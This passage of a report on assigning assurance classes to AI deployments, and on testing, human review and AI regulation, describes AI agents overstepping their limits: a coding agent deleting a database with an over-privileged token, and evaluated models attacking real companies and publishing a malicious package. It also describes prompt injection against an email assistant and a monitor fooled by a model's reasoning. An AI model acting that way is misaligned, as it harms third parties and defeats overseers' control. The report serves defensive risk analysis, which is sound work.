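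A second model can still be worth having if it receives different information. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions proposed by the company's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. An attacker's text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. It still missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. This protection is useful but far too weak to lower a class.

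An instruction in the prompt is a weaker safeguard still. The same model reads both the instruction "never send attachments without asking" and the attacker's email, so an attack that misleads it about the email may also mislead it about the instruction. Prompt instructions can also fail without an attacker. Summer Yue's agent started deleting her mail after it lost the instruction to ask first. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the system where possible, because agents may bypass or forget instructions in the prompt.

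By contrast, a permission works the same way whatever the model has read. If the assistant's account cannot send mail outside the company, a persuasive email doesn't change that. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue for limiting an agent's privileges outside the model that generates its actions. This works only if the agent can't change the permission in practice. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token with far wider powers than its task needed, so its intended limits didn't stop it.

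| Safeguard for (d) | What could defeat it along with the model | Could it lower the class? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | The same email | No |
| A second model that reads the email | The same email | No |
| A second model that sees only the proposed action | A harmful action that looks ordinary | Not by itself |
| A mail server rule that the assistant cannot change | Someone with administrator access | Yes |
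| The owner's approval | Haste, or a misleading summary | Sometimes |

### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

The owner's approval is the hardest entry to judge. A person doesn't share a model's training and can notice things that no rule anticipates. But people often rely on the system they are supposed to check, a tendency called *automation bias*, and then they miss its mistakes.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how errors in ChatGPT's recommendations affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning (Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI critically, each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate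 errors. These doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct recommendations. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients. It had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that AI made the doctors worse overall. The result is worrying because the conditions were so favourable. The doctors had 75 minutes, relevant expertise and recent training about exactly this risk. Few people approving an agent's request have any of those.

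People without expertise can do badly even when the model is right. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group using other sources of their choice. Participants often left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the reply. The study tested advice rather than approval, but it is a good reason not to assume that a person using a model is at least as reliable as the model alone.

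In practice, people seldom refuse an agent's permission requests. Anthropic's auto mode post reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is not obviously worse for code that they can restore but would be worse for email, which they can't take back once it is sent.

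A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were fine. IMDA suggests that a low refusal rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, while Utah treats high agreement between doctors and the AI as evidence that the AI is ready for more autonomy. The same figure can't support both conclusions. If doctors in the acne pilot see the proposed prescription before they make up their own minds, 95% agreement could mean a good system, uncritical doctors, or both.

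An organisation can tell these apart in two fairly simple ways. It can have reviewers write down their own decision before they see the model's, at least for a sample of cases. Or it can plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check.

### Keeping review effective

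*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias as the characteristic problems of designs with a person in the loop. Approval fatigue depends partly on the number of requests. If the assistant in (d) sends 40 emails a day and a careful check of each takes 30 seconds, the owner would spend 20 minutes a day on approvals and would probably stop reading the emails within a week. If only emails with attachments or to new addresses need approval, there may be two or three requests a day, and the owner might read them.

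Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, is similarly selective, reading files without asking but needing approval to change them or run a command. A user can permanently approve a type of command, but the system still asks if a later command of that type looks suspicious. When a command is hard to read, the agent explains in plain language what the command will do. This helps an honest user, but because the agent writes the explanation, it offers no protection if an attacker has taken control of the agent.

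This is a serious weakness in (d). Most of the attacks in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. An owner who approves "reply to supplier with requested document" relying on the assistant's summary may be approving what the attacker wants. Ordinary software should instead take the recipient's address and the attachment directly from the outgoing message and show them on the approval screen.

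IMDA's other suggestions are mostly inexpensive:

- ask for a written reason before a high-risk approval;
- let reviewers edit a proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it;
- record how long each decision takes, since very short times may indicate fatigue;
- look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's;
- train reviewers on the agent's common failures, and make sure they know the subject;
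- refuse the action if no reviewer is available.

The last item is the easiest to get wrong. A company under pressure might let requests through if nobody answers within an hour, so the approval step would only delay them. IMDA offers no evidence of how much any of these measures helps, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that training alone is not enough.

### When a human check should lower the class

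Some frameworks readily assign a use to a lower tier because a person reviews the output. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. Their lowest tier includes "human-reviewed drafting" and their highest covers healthcare, so a model that drafts discharge letters for a hospital doctor to sign seems to belong in both. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, by contrast, human involvement does not change a system's legal tier.

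For the two-axis scheme, a position between these seems right. A human check should lower the class by one at most, and only if:

- the system blocks the action until the person approves it, and nothing the model writes can get round this;
- the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the model;
- the reviewer has the expertise and time to decide, and no penalty for refusing;
- the reviewer catches nearly all planted errors at a normal workload.

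"Nearly all" is vague, and the right figure depends on the harm. If a reviewer misses one planted overdose in ten, the review should not lower a prescription tool's class.

Suppose a doctor reviews every renewal in (c), using the patient's medical record and not just the tool's summary. If tests with planted errors go well, the tool could be in class 2 (3). Under IEC 62304, the tool could drop straight to class A, but that looks too generous given the trial evidence on doctors. If the company later checks only a 10% sample, as the Utah pilots do, most renewals reach the patient with no prior check, and the tool returns to class 3. The company would then need the stronger safeguards, so it should have them in place before the first stage ends.

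The owner's approval in (d) doesn't meet the conditions, because the owner is busy, has no training and mostly sees what the assistant presents. Class 4 still requires the approval, since it will stop some bad messages, but the assistant stays in class 4. An owner who wants a lower class would do better to stop the assistant from sending mail outside the company.

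## Can testing show that a use meets its class, and how long does the result hold?

If the company behind (c), the prescription renewal tool, runs 3,000 test renewals and doctors find no dangerous mistakes, the company can say with reasonable confidence that such mistakes occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals, but only if the tests resemble real use. The owner of the email assistant in (d) could run just as many tests and learn much less.

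### How many clean tests a claim needs

Write r for the chance that a system fails on any one occasion. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − r)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the value of r at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

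| Tests with no failure | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If the developers fix the fault, they can't simply continue the earlier count, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

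The number of tests needed grows quickly as the allowed failure rate falls. The emergency shutdown for the chemical tank, which may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, would need 15,000 clean tests. A medical service that gives a million answers a day could pass 300,000 tests and still give up to ten dangerous answers every day. Someone also has to check whether each test answer was right, and at a minute each, 300,000 answers would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. A second model could do the checking, but if it misses half of the failures, 3,000 clean tests support only a claim of at most 1 failure in 500.

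Repeating similar tests adds little evidence. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on reading saved web pages and listing the official hazard warnings for a chemical. The 270 calls covered only nine chemicals, and the paper puts the effective sample size between 9 and 267. If every call had succeeded, the results would support a failure rate below 28% with an effective sample size of 9, or below about 1% with 267.

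### What testing can't show about very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated what such limits mean for aircraft. A typical requirement allows one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the software would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

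Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that if a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running that long again before its first failure. Someone who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. By the same reasoning, if the shop's chatbot in (b) handled 3,000 test messages without a failure, it would have about even odds of handling the next 3,000 without one, which is nine days of use at 10,000 messages a month.

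Few deployers need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test can hardly run faster than a real flight. But if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for even one failure in a billion hours would take only 1.3 years. Many language model uses receive inputs slowly. A small clinic might need a year to collect 3,000 renewals, but a tester could run that many in an afternoon.

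In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. With longer tests, more of the remaining doubt is about whether the test equipment works properly and whether the verdicts on the results can be trusted. How much testing can show depends on the system, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that people cited their earlier paper for a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, which it never gave.

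### Where open input breaks the rule

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester draws tests from the use's operational profile. In the earlier notation, r is Σ p(x) · f(x), so the tester can estimate r from a sample only if they know p(x), the frequency of each input.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example of how much the profile matters. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get right answers about 84% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the same model would be right about 62% of the time.

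For (d), the profile changes whenever the owner takes on a client or joins a mailing list. Last year's inbox is still a fair sample of ordinary mail but a poor sample of attacks, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random. If one email in a million would make the assistant leak a document, a random sample of 300,000 has only a 26% chance of containing one. Zhao therefore separates reliability claims from security claims, which need tests by people who adapt their attacks.

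Rare requests are hard to test with a random sample, even when nobody is hostile. If one message in 1,000 to the shop's chatbot is about a medical symptom, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three. If the chatbot handles all three well, its failure rate on medical questions could still be as high as 63%, at the same 95% confidence. The overall failure rate would look excellent, even though most of the possible harm would be in a category the shop had barely tested. The shop can write several hundred medical questions and test those separately, but this works only for categories that somebody has thought of.

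Some researchers try to forecast the rare cases instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used results from 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst query among as many as 90,000. Its better method generally became more accurate with more test queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but these came from the same collection as the seen ones, 309 questions in 25 wordings each, and a stranger's email may not resemble any of them.

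### Covering the whole questionnaire

The prescription tool in (c) avoids most of these problems. If its questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions and its list has 20 drugs, there are 2^10 × 20 = 20,480 possible requests. The company can test each one ten times to allow for randomness in the model's answers. It doesn't need to know which requests are common, and a patient can't submit a combination the company hasn't tested.

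A fixed form also removes differences in wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format without changing the meaning shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In (c), the company's own code writes the model's input in the same format every time.

The more open the input, the less a deployer can infer from tests about next month's use, however many tests they run. This is the strongest technical reason for treating input openness as an axis.

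None of this makes the prescription tool's answers correct, because a model can give the wrong answer to all 20,480 requests. Tunctürk and colleagues gave their three models the same fixed instructions and the same few pages, so the input was about as narrow as it can be. On chemicals with several warnings, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can run on their own computers, failed in 30 of 70.

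The objection is correct, but it doesn't count against the axis. Low openness makes mistakes easier to find, not rarer, and 70 runs were enough to show that the small model was unfit for the job. The tests can't find a mistake that the people checking the answers also make. For example, if the company's rules allow renewals for too long without an assessment, as the Utah Medical Licensing Board feared, all 20,480 requests could still pass.

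### Refusing what lies outside the tested range

A deployer can regain some of this advantage for a more open use by declaring an operating range and refusing everything outside it, much as makers of self-driving cars limit a car to certain roads and weather. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that risk management starts by setting out the intended use and operating conditions. The shop can set these out for its chatbot, even if the model's developer can't do so for the model.

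*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set both the range of inputs and the highest acceptable failure rate. A statistical test would then check whether the system stays below that rate. Separating these steps is sensible, because engineers have no special authority to decide how many failures the public should accept. The test makes small random changes to known inputs and measures how often the output goes wrong. It suits images from a braking system's camera better than email, since changing one word in an email can reverse its meaning. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks.

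The limits on a system's operating range can also fail. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats the operating range of a caregiving robot as a separate layer with its own failure probability. In its illustrative figures, the user, operating-range and functional layers have a 95%, 90% and 92% chance of holding, respectively. If the layers were independent, all three would hold about 79% of the time.

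An aerospace engineer has proposed a finer boundary, based on how close a question is to what the model has learned. Engineers trust a model of a wing at speeds where they have checked it in a wind tunnel, and treat anything beyond that as extrapolation. A language model could come with scores for how well its training covered the topic, how close the question is to familiar examples, and how stable the answer is when someone rewords the question. In the engineer's invented example, multiplying the scores gives 86% for a standard question about wire thickness and 12% for a request to diagnose Lyme disease from symptoms.

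A deployer can already test the effect of rewording. The other two scores would require information about training data that developers seldom publish. Nobody has shown that the three scores can be multiplied together. The proposal would help with the customer who asks the shop about numb toes, but probably not with prompt injection, because an attacker can write in familiar language.

### Releasing slowly and watching the results

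Real use is the best source of representative inputs, so a staged release also serves as a test. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could have less demanding targets early in their service life, in which case launching would mean openly deciding how much risk to accept. The early stages provide little evidence by themselves. If all 100 patients in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot received a suitable prescription, that would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, so safety at that stage depends mostly on the doctors' approval.

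Monitoring continues the test after launch. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop should expect about ten bad answers a month. This assumes that queries are independent and nobody is attacking the system, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for such estimates. If the shop finds 25, something has probably changed, but if it finds none, its monitoring is most likely missing them.

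### A safety case instead of a class

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that one system is safe enough in one setting. The owner of (d) might argue that no stranger can make the assistant send a confidential file outside the company, because:

- the mail server blocks attachments and copied file contents to outside addresses, according to tests of the rule;
- the assistant can't change that rule, according to the permissions on its account;
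- it has no other way to send data out, according to a list of its tools and a record of its network traffic.

A reviewer should probably spend the most time on the last claim, since web requests and calendar invitations can also carry data. The argument doesn't require an estimate of how often the model follows strangers' instructions, and no test can provide a stable one.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini favoured reasoning about specific evidence over compliance schemes, which they thought gave people little incentive to learn. They had warned in 1993 that engineers usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly, and a safety case can have the same fault. Its author normally wants the system approved, so someone else needs to look for the gaps. A safety case is also too much work for a landlord's repair tool. An organisation with 50 uses could classify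 them all first, then write safety cases for the few in class 4.

### How a class goes out of date

A test result applies to one version of a use. Zhao counts the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, the filters and the routing of requests as parts of that version. A change in the users, or in the person or program judging the answers, can also invalidate the result. If a provider replaces the model behind (c), the 20,480 clean results apply only to the old version. An update can also change the worst credible harm, as when Clinton's incident agent started asking another agent for code changes after a model upgrade.

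Some changes happen without an update. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that an agent with a lasting memory may store harmful content and later treat it as established knowledge. Suppose the owner of (d) turns on such a memory, and a stranger writes that a supplier's invoices should now go to a new address. Weeks later, the assistant might retrieve that as a fact about the supplier. Tests that each begin with an empty memory would not detect this, so Kasneci and Kasneci recommend testing long sequences of interactions and reporting safety measures over time.

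Wider access changes the class more visibly. If the landlord in (a) lets tenants fill in the menus, different people supply the input, and some tenants will learn which answers move them up the queue.

Connecting agents to each other can change both the openness and consequence grades. If the repair tool's ranking goes to a second agent that hires contractors, a bad ranking now leads to misspent money. An agent that reads only another agent's output can still be exposed to open input, because a summary of a stranger's email may still contain the stranger's instructions. Errors also accumulate, so if five agents each independently succeed 99% of the time, all five succeed only about 95% of the time.

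Adding agents to check each other may not help much. When Tunctürk and colleagues had their three models vote, the estimated failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2%, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone. Their estimate was deliberately pessimistic, and the vote failed in only one of 90 actual runs, but the best model failed in none. If the program that counts the votes failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage even over the second-best model. A vote also can't correct an error that all three models received from an earlier agent.

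### Security tests that were not isolated

Sometimes the deployer was wrong about the setting from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

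In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third model broke into another company's system but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

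The two-axis scheme describes Anthropic's mistake quite well, although Anthropic did not use it. On a sealed network with invented data, the worst credible harm is low and no stranger can write the input, so the tests belong in class 1. With internet access, both grades are high and the class is 4. The tests should have been labelled "class 1 (4)", with the sealed network as the safeguard justifying the lower class. In its July report, Anthropic concedes that a range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up, says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

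Earlier testing had not revealed these failures. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its boundaries. It calls building tests that represent real deployment an open research problem, which is the same problem as the missing operational profile. The failures were also rare. The first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, so a random check of 3,000 runs would have had roughly a 12% chance of including at least one.

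In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The later conclusion matters a great deal for training but less for classification, because an assessor already assumes that the model will misbehave.

The September assessment also reports that one of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

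Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

### When to classify a use again

A deployer can write down in advance which events reopen the classification. This list is illustrative, like the scheme itself.

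| Event | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or wider permission | The shop connects its chatbot to customer orders | Consequence |
| New authors or a new form of input | The questionnaire in (c) gains a free-text box | Openness |
| A new model, prompt or document source | The provider retires the old model | Test results, then both grades |
| Lasting memory | The assistant in (d) starts keeping notes on senders | Openness |
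| Another program acts on the output | A second agent hires contractors from the repair queue | Consequence |
| A change to a safeguard that lowered the class | Someone edits the mail server rule | The class in brackets |
| People rely on the output in a new way | Customers act on the chatbot's medical answers | Consequence |
| An incident or near miss, including at another company | A similar agent deletes its own backups | The assumptions behind both grades |
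| A fixed date | Twelve months since the last review | Everything |

Most of these reviews can be short. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's greeting doesn't justify another 3,000 tests. Zhao suggests light monitoring between occasional full assessments.

Noticing the event is harder, especially when a provider changes a rented model without announcing it. The owner of (d) could keep 200 test emails, including some old attacks, and run them every night in a copy of the mailbox that can't send anything. By the 3/n rule, 200 clean results support only a failure rate below 1.5%, which is far too weak to justify a class. But if the assistant acts differently on an email it has handled correctly for months, the owner knows to review the classification that morning.

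## How do current laws and company rules sort AI uses?

Laws mostly sort AI by what it is for and whom it affects, and very few consider who can write the input. The legal tier of (c), the prescription renewal tool, would therefore stay the same even if the company behind it tested all 20,480 possible requests and found no mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure of AI use in a third group, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build a recognition database.

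Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A provider may not put a system on the market if either of these is true:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
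- users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against this.

The second condition is the closest the Act comes to classifying a system by input openness. It depends on what people can get the product to do, so a provider can't escape it by describing the product as a general image editor. The provider must also account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards, and correct misuse that people report. If an image tool let users choose only from menus of furniture and wallpaper, its provider would have almost no misuse to prevent.

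### Two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes to high-risk status.

The first is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. These laws cover medical devices. The prescription tool would probably be high-risk on this basis, since EU device law requires outside assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions.

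The July amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only helps users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exception is similar to the assumption of failure in IEC 62304.

The second route is a list of uses in the Act's Annex III. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
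- employment;
- essential services, such as public benefits and credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration;
- justice and elections.

The list covers only specified uses within each area. In recruitment, for example, it includes software that sorts CVs but not software that books interview rooms.

Providers of high-risk systems have broadly the same duties, however the system came to be classified as high-risk. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. The Act doesn't divide high-risk systems into levels like SIL 1 to SIL 4, although providers can adapt the details of these duties to the system's purpose.

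Input openness matters once a system is classified as high-risk, because the provider's security duty covers inputs that an attacker has designed to make the system fail, including hostile text. But exposure to hostile text doesn't affect whether the system is classified as high-risk.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The hiring examples in the table are invented.

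| Condition | Example in hiring |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Putting CVs into a standard layout |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Polishing the wording of a recruiter's completed assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter | Showing that one recruiter rejected far more applicants than colleagues did |
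| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating applicants' certificates |

The law firm Freshfields describes similar examples of narrow procedural tasks, including turning unstructured data into structured data.

None of these exemptions applies if the system *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or reliability. If the CV formatter also estimates which applicants are likely to leave within a year, it is high-risk, even if that is a minor feature.

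The provider decides whether an exemption under Article 6(3) applies. It must record its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the record to the authorities on request. The provider can argue mainly from the task it intends the system to do. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer that wants a lower class must also justify it, but has to argue from what happens when the software fails.

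### Chatbots and general-purpose models

The shop's chatbot in (b) falls under the Act's transparency duties, which are much lighter. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The transparency duties also require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on generated content. Providers whose content generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

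The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind all four example uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by risk and these models by capability. All providers of general-purpose models must provide some documentation, including a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, such as testing for attacks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

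### The dates as they now stand

| Rules | They apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth ban | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The July amendments postponed the two dates for the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published. A company that follows such standards is legally presumed to comply. Until the rest appear, providers have little official guidance on how to prove that their systems are accurate and secure, as the law requires.

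High-risk systems already in use when their rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendments also created codes that sort AI by technology, with separate entries for structured data, text, generative AI and "Agentic AI". The codes only describe which systems an assessment body is competent to examine, and they don't affect a system's tier.

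### Canada's questionnaire and four levels

Canada's rules for its own federal departments come closest to an assurance class. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support *administrative decisions*, which are official decisions affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests. Each system gets an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels require more checks.

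A Canadian government department finds an AI system's impact level by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about how it reduces that risk. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum points for each risk area.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
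| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk deducts 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a department uses a language model to recommend whether to grant a benefit, and the system scores 90 points. That is 53% of the maximum, or Level III. With good enough safeguards the score becomes

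90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45%,

which is Level II. The deduction changes the level only for scores fairly close to a boundary, so it is more cautious than IEC 62304, where an external risk control can take software from class C to class A. Carrying out the measures that a level requires doesn't lower that level either. A department has to complete a new assessment to change it.

The level determines the requirements in the table. The numbers of experts come from the Government of Canada's newer *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other requirements come from the directive's April 2023 text, which the Treasury Board has since amended.

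| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
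| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Reviewers first check the department's answers, because a wrong answer could place the system at the wrong level. The department must also publish the assessment, so outsiders can see how it reached its score.

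The first weakness I see in the scoring is that it adds together the points from every area. A system with the maximum score for impact and nothing elsewhere would get 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is only Level II. A real system would score points in other areas too, but a low score on data can still offset a very serious impact. Liu and colleagues rejected this kind of trade-off in their scheme for agents.

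The second is that when nobody knows the answer to a question, the instructions tell the department to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk it is the opposite of IEC 62304, which keeps unclassified software in the highest class.

Input openness has little effect on the score. The risk that someone will exploit the system falls under the project area, which is worth only 13% of the points in total. The assessment also covers where input data come from and how the department collects them. A department that started accepting free-text letters from applicants might add a few points to its score without changing level.

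Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive's scope depends on the decision rather than the technology. The directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officials, but not one that directs the public to government websites. It also covers a tool that summarises an applicant's file for an official, even though the official makes the decision.

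### Decisions about people in the United States and South Korea

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 defines *high-impact AI* for US federal agencies as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before launch, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who run them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using any system that didn't, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use.

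South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also has a high-impact category. It covers AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including healthcare, drinking water, transport, hiring and loans. Companies must manage the risks, explain results where technically possible, and have people supervise the system. A company unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry. The government promised to wait at least a year before issuing fines.

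Colorado's 2024 law would have regulated "high-risk" AI much as the EU does, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the new law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions in certain "covered domains". Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarises its requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

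Some of the disclosures apply only after an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes an adverse outcome as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms. Both a refusal and a higher insurance price could therefore count.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may be delayed. The attorney general has to finish the detailed rules, and the AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. In June 2026, LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it decides on xAI's request for an injunction.

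These laws differ in how much the AI has to contribute to a decision before they apply. Canada's directive applies if the AI contributes at all, Colorado's law if it materially influences the decision, and the US federal high-impact category if its output is a principal basis for the decision. If an official reads an AI summary along with the full file, Canada's directive would cover the summary, Colorado's law might if the decision were in a covered domain, and the US federal category probably wouldn't. Under all three, coverage doesn't depend on whether a stranger could have influenced the summary.

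### When the FDA treats advice software as a medical device

Software that advises doctors can fall outside US medical device regulation altogether. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets it. The software has to pass all four of these tests:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
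2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, not a patient's.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is likely to avoid regulation as a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows the reasoning behind them. Software that gives time-critical directions or does not show its reasoning is unlikely to avoid it.

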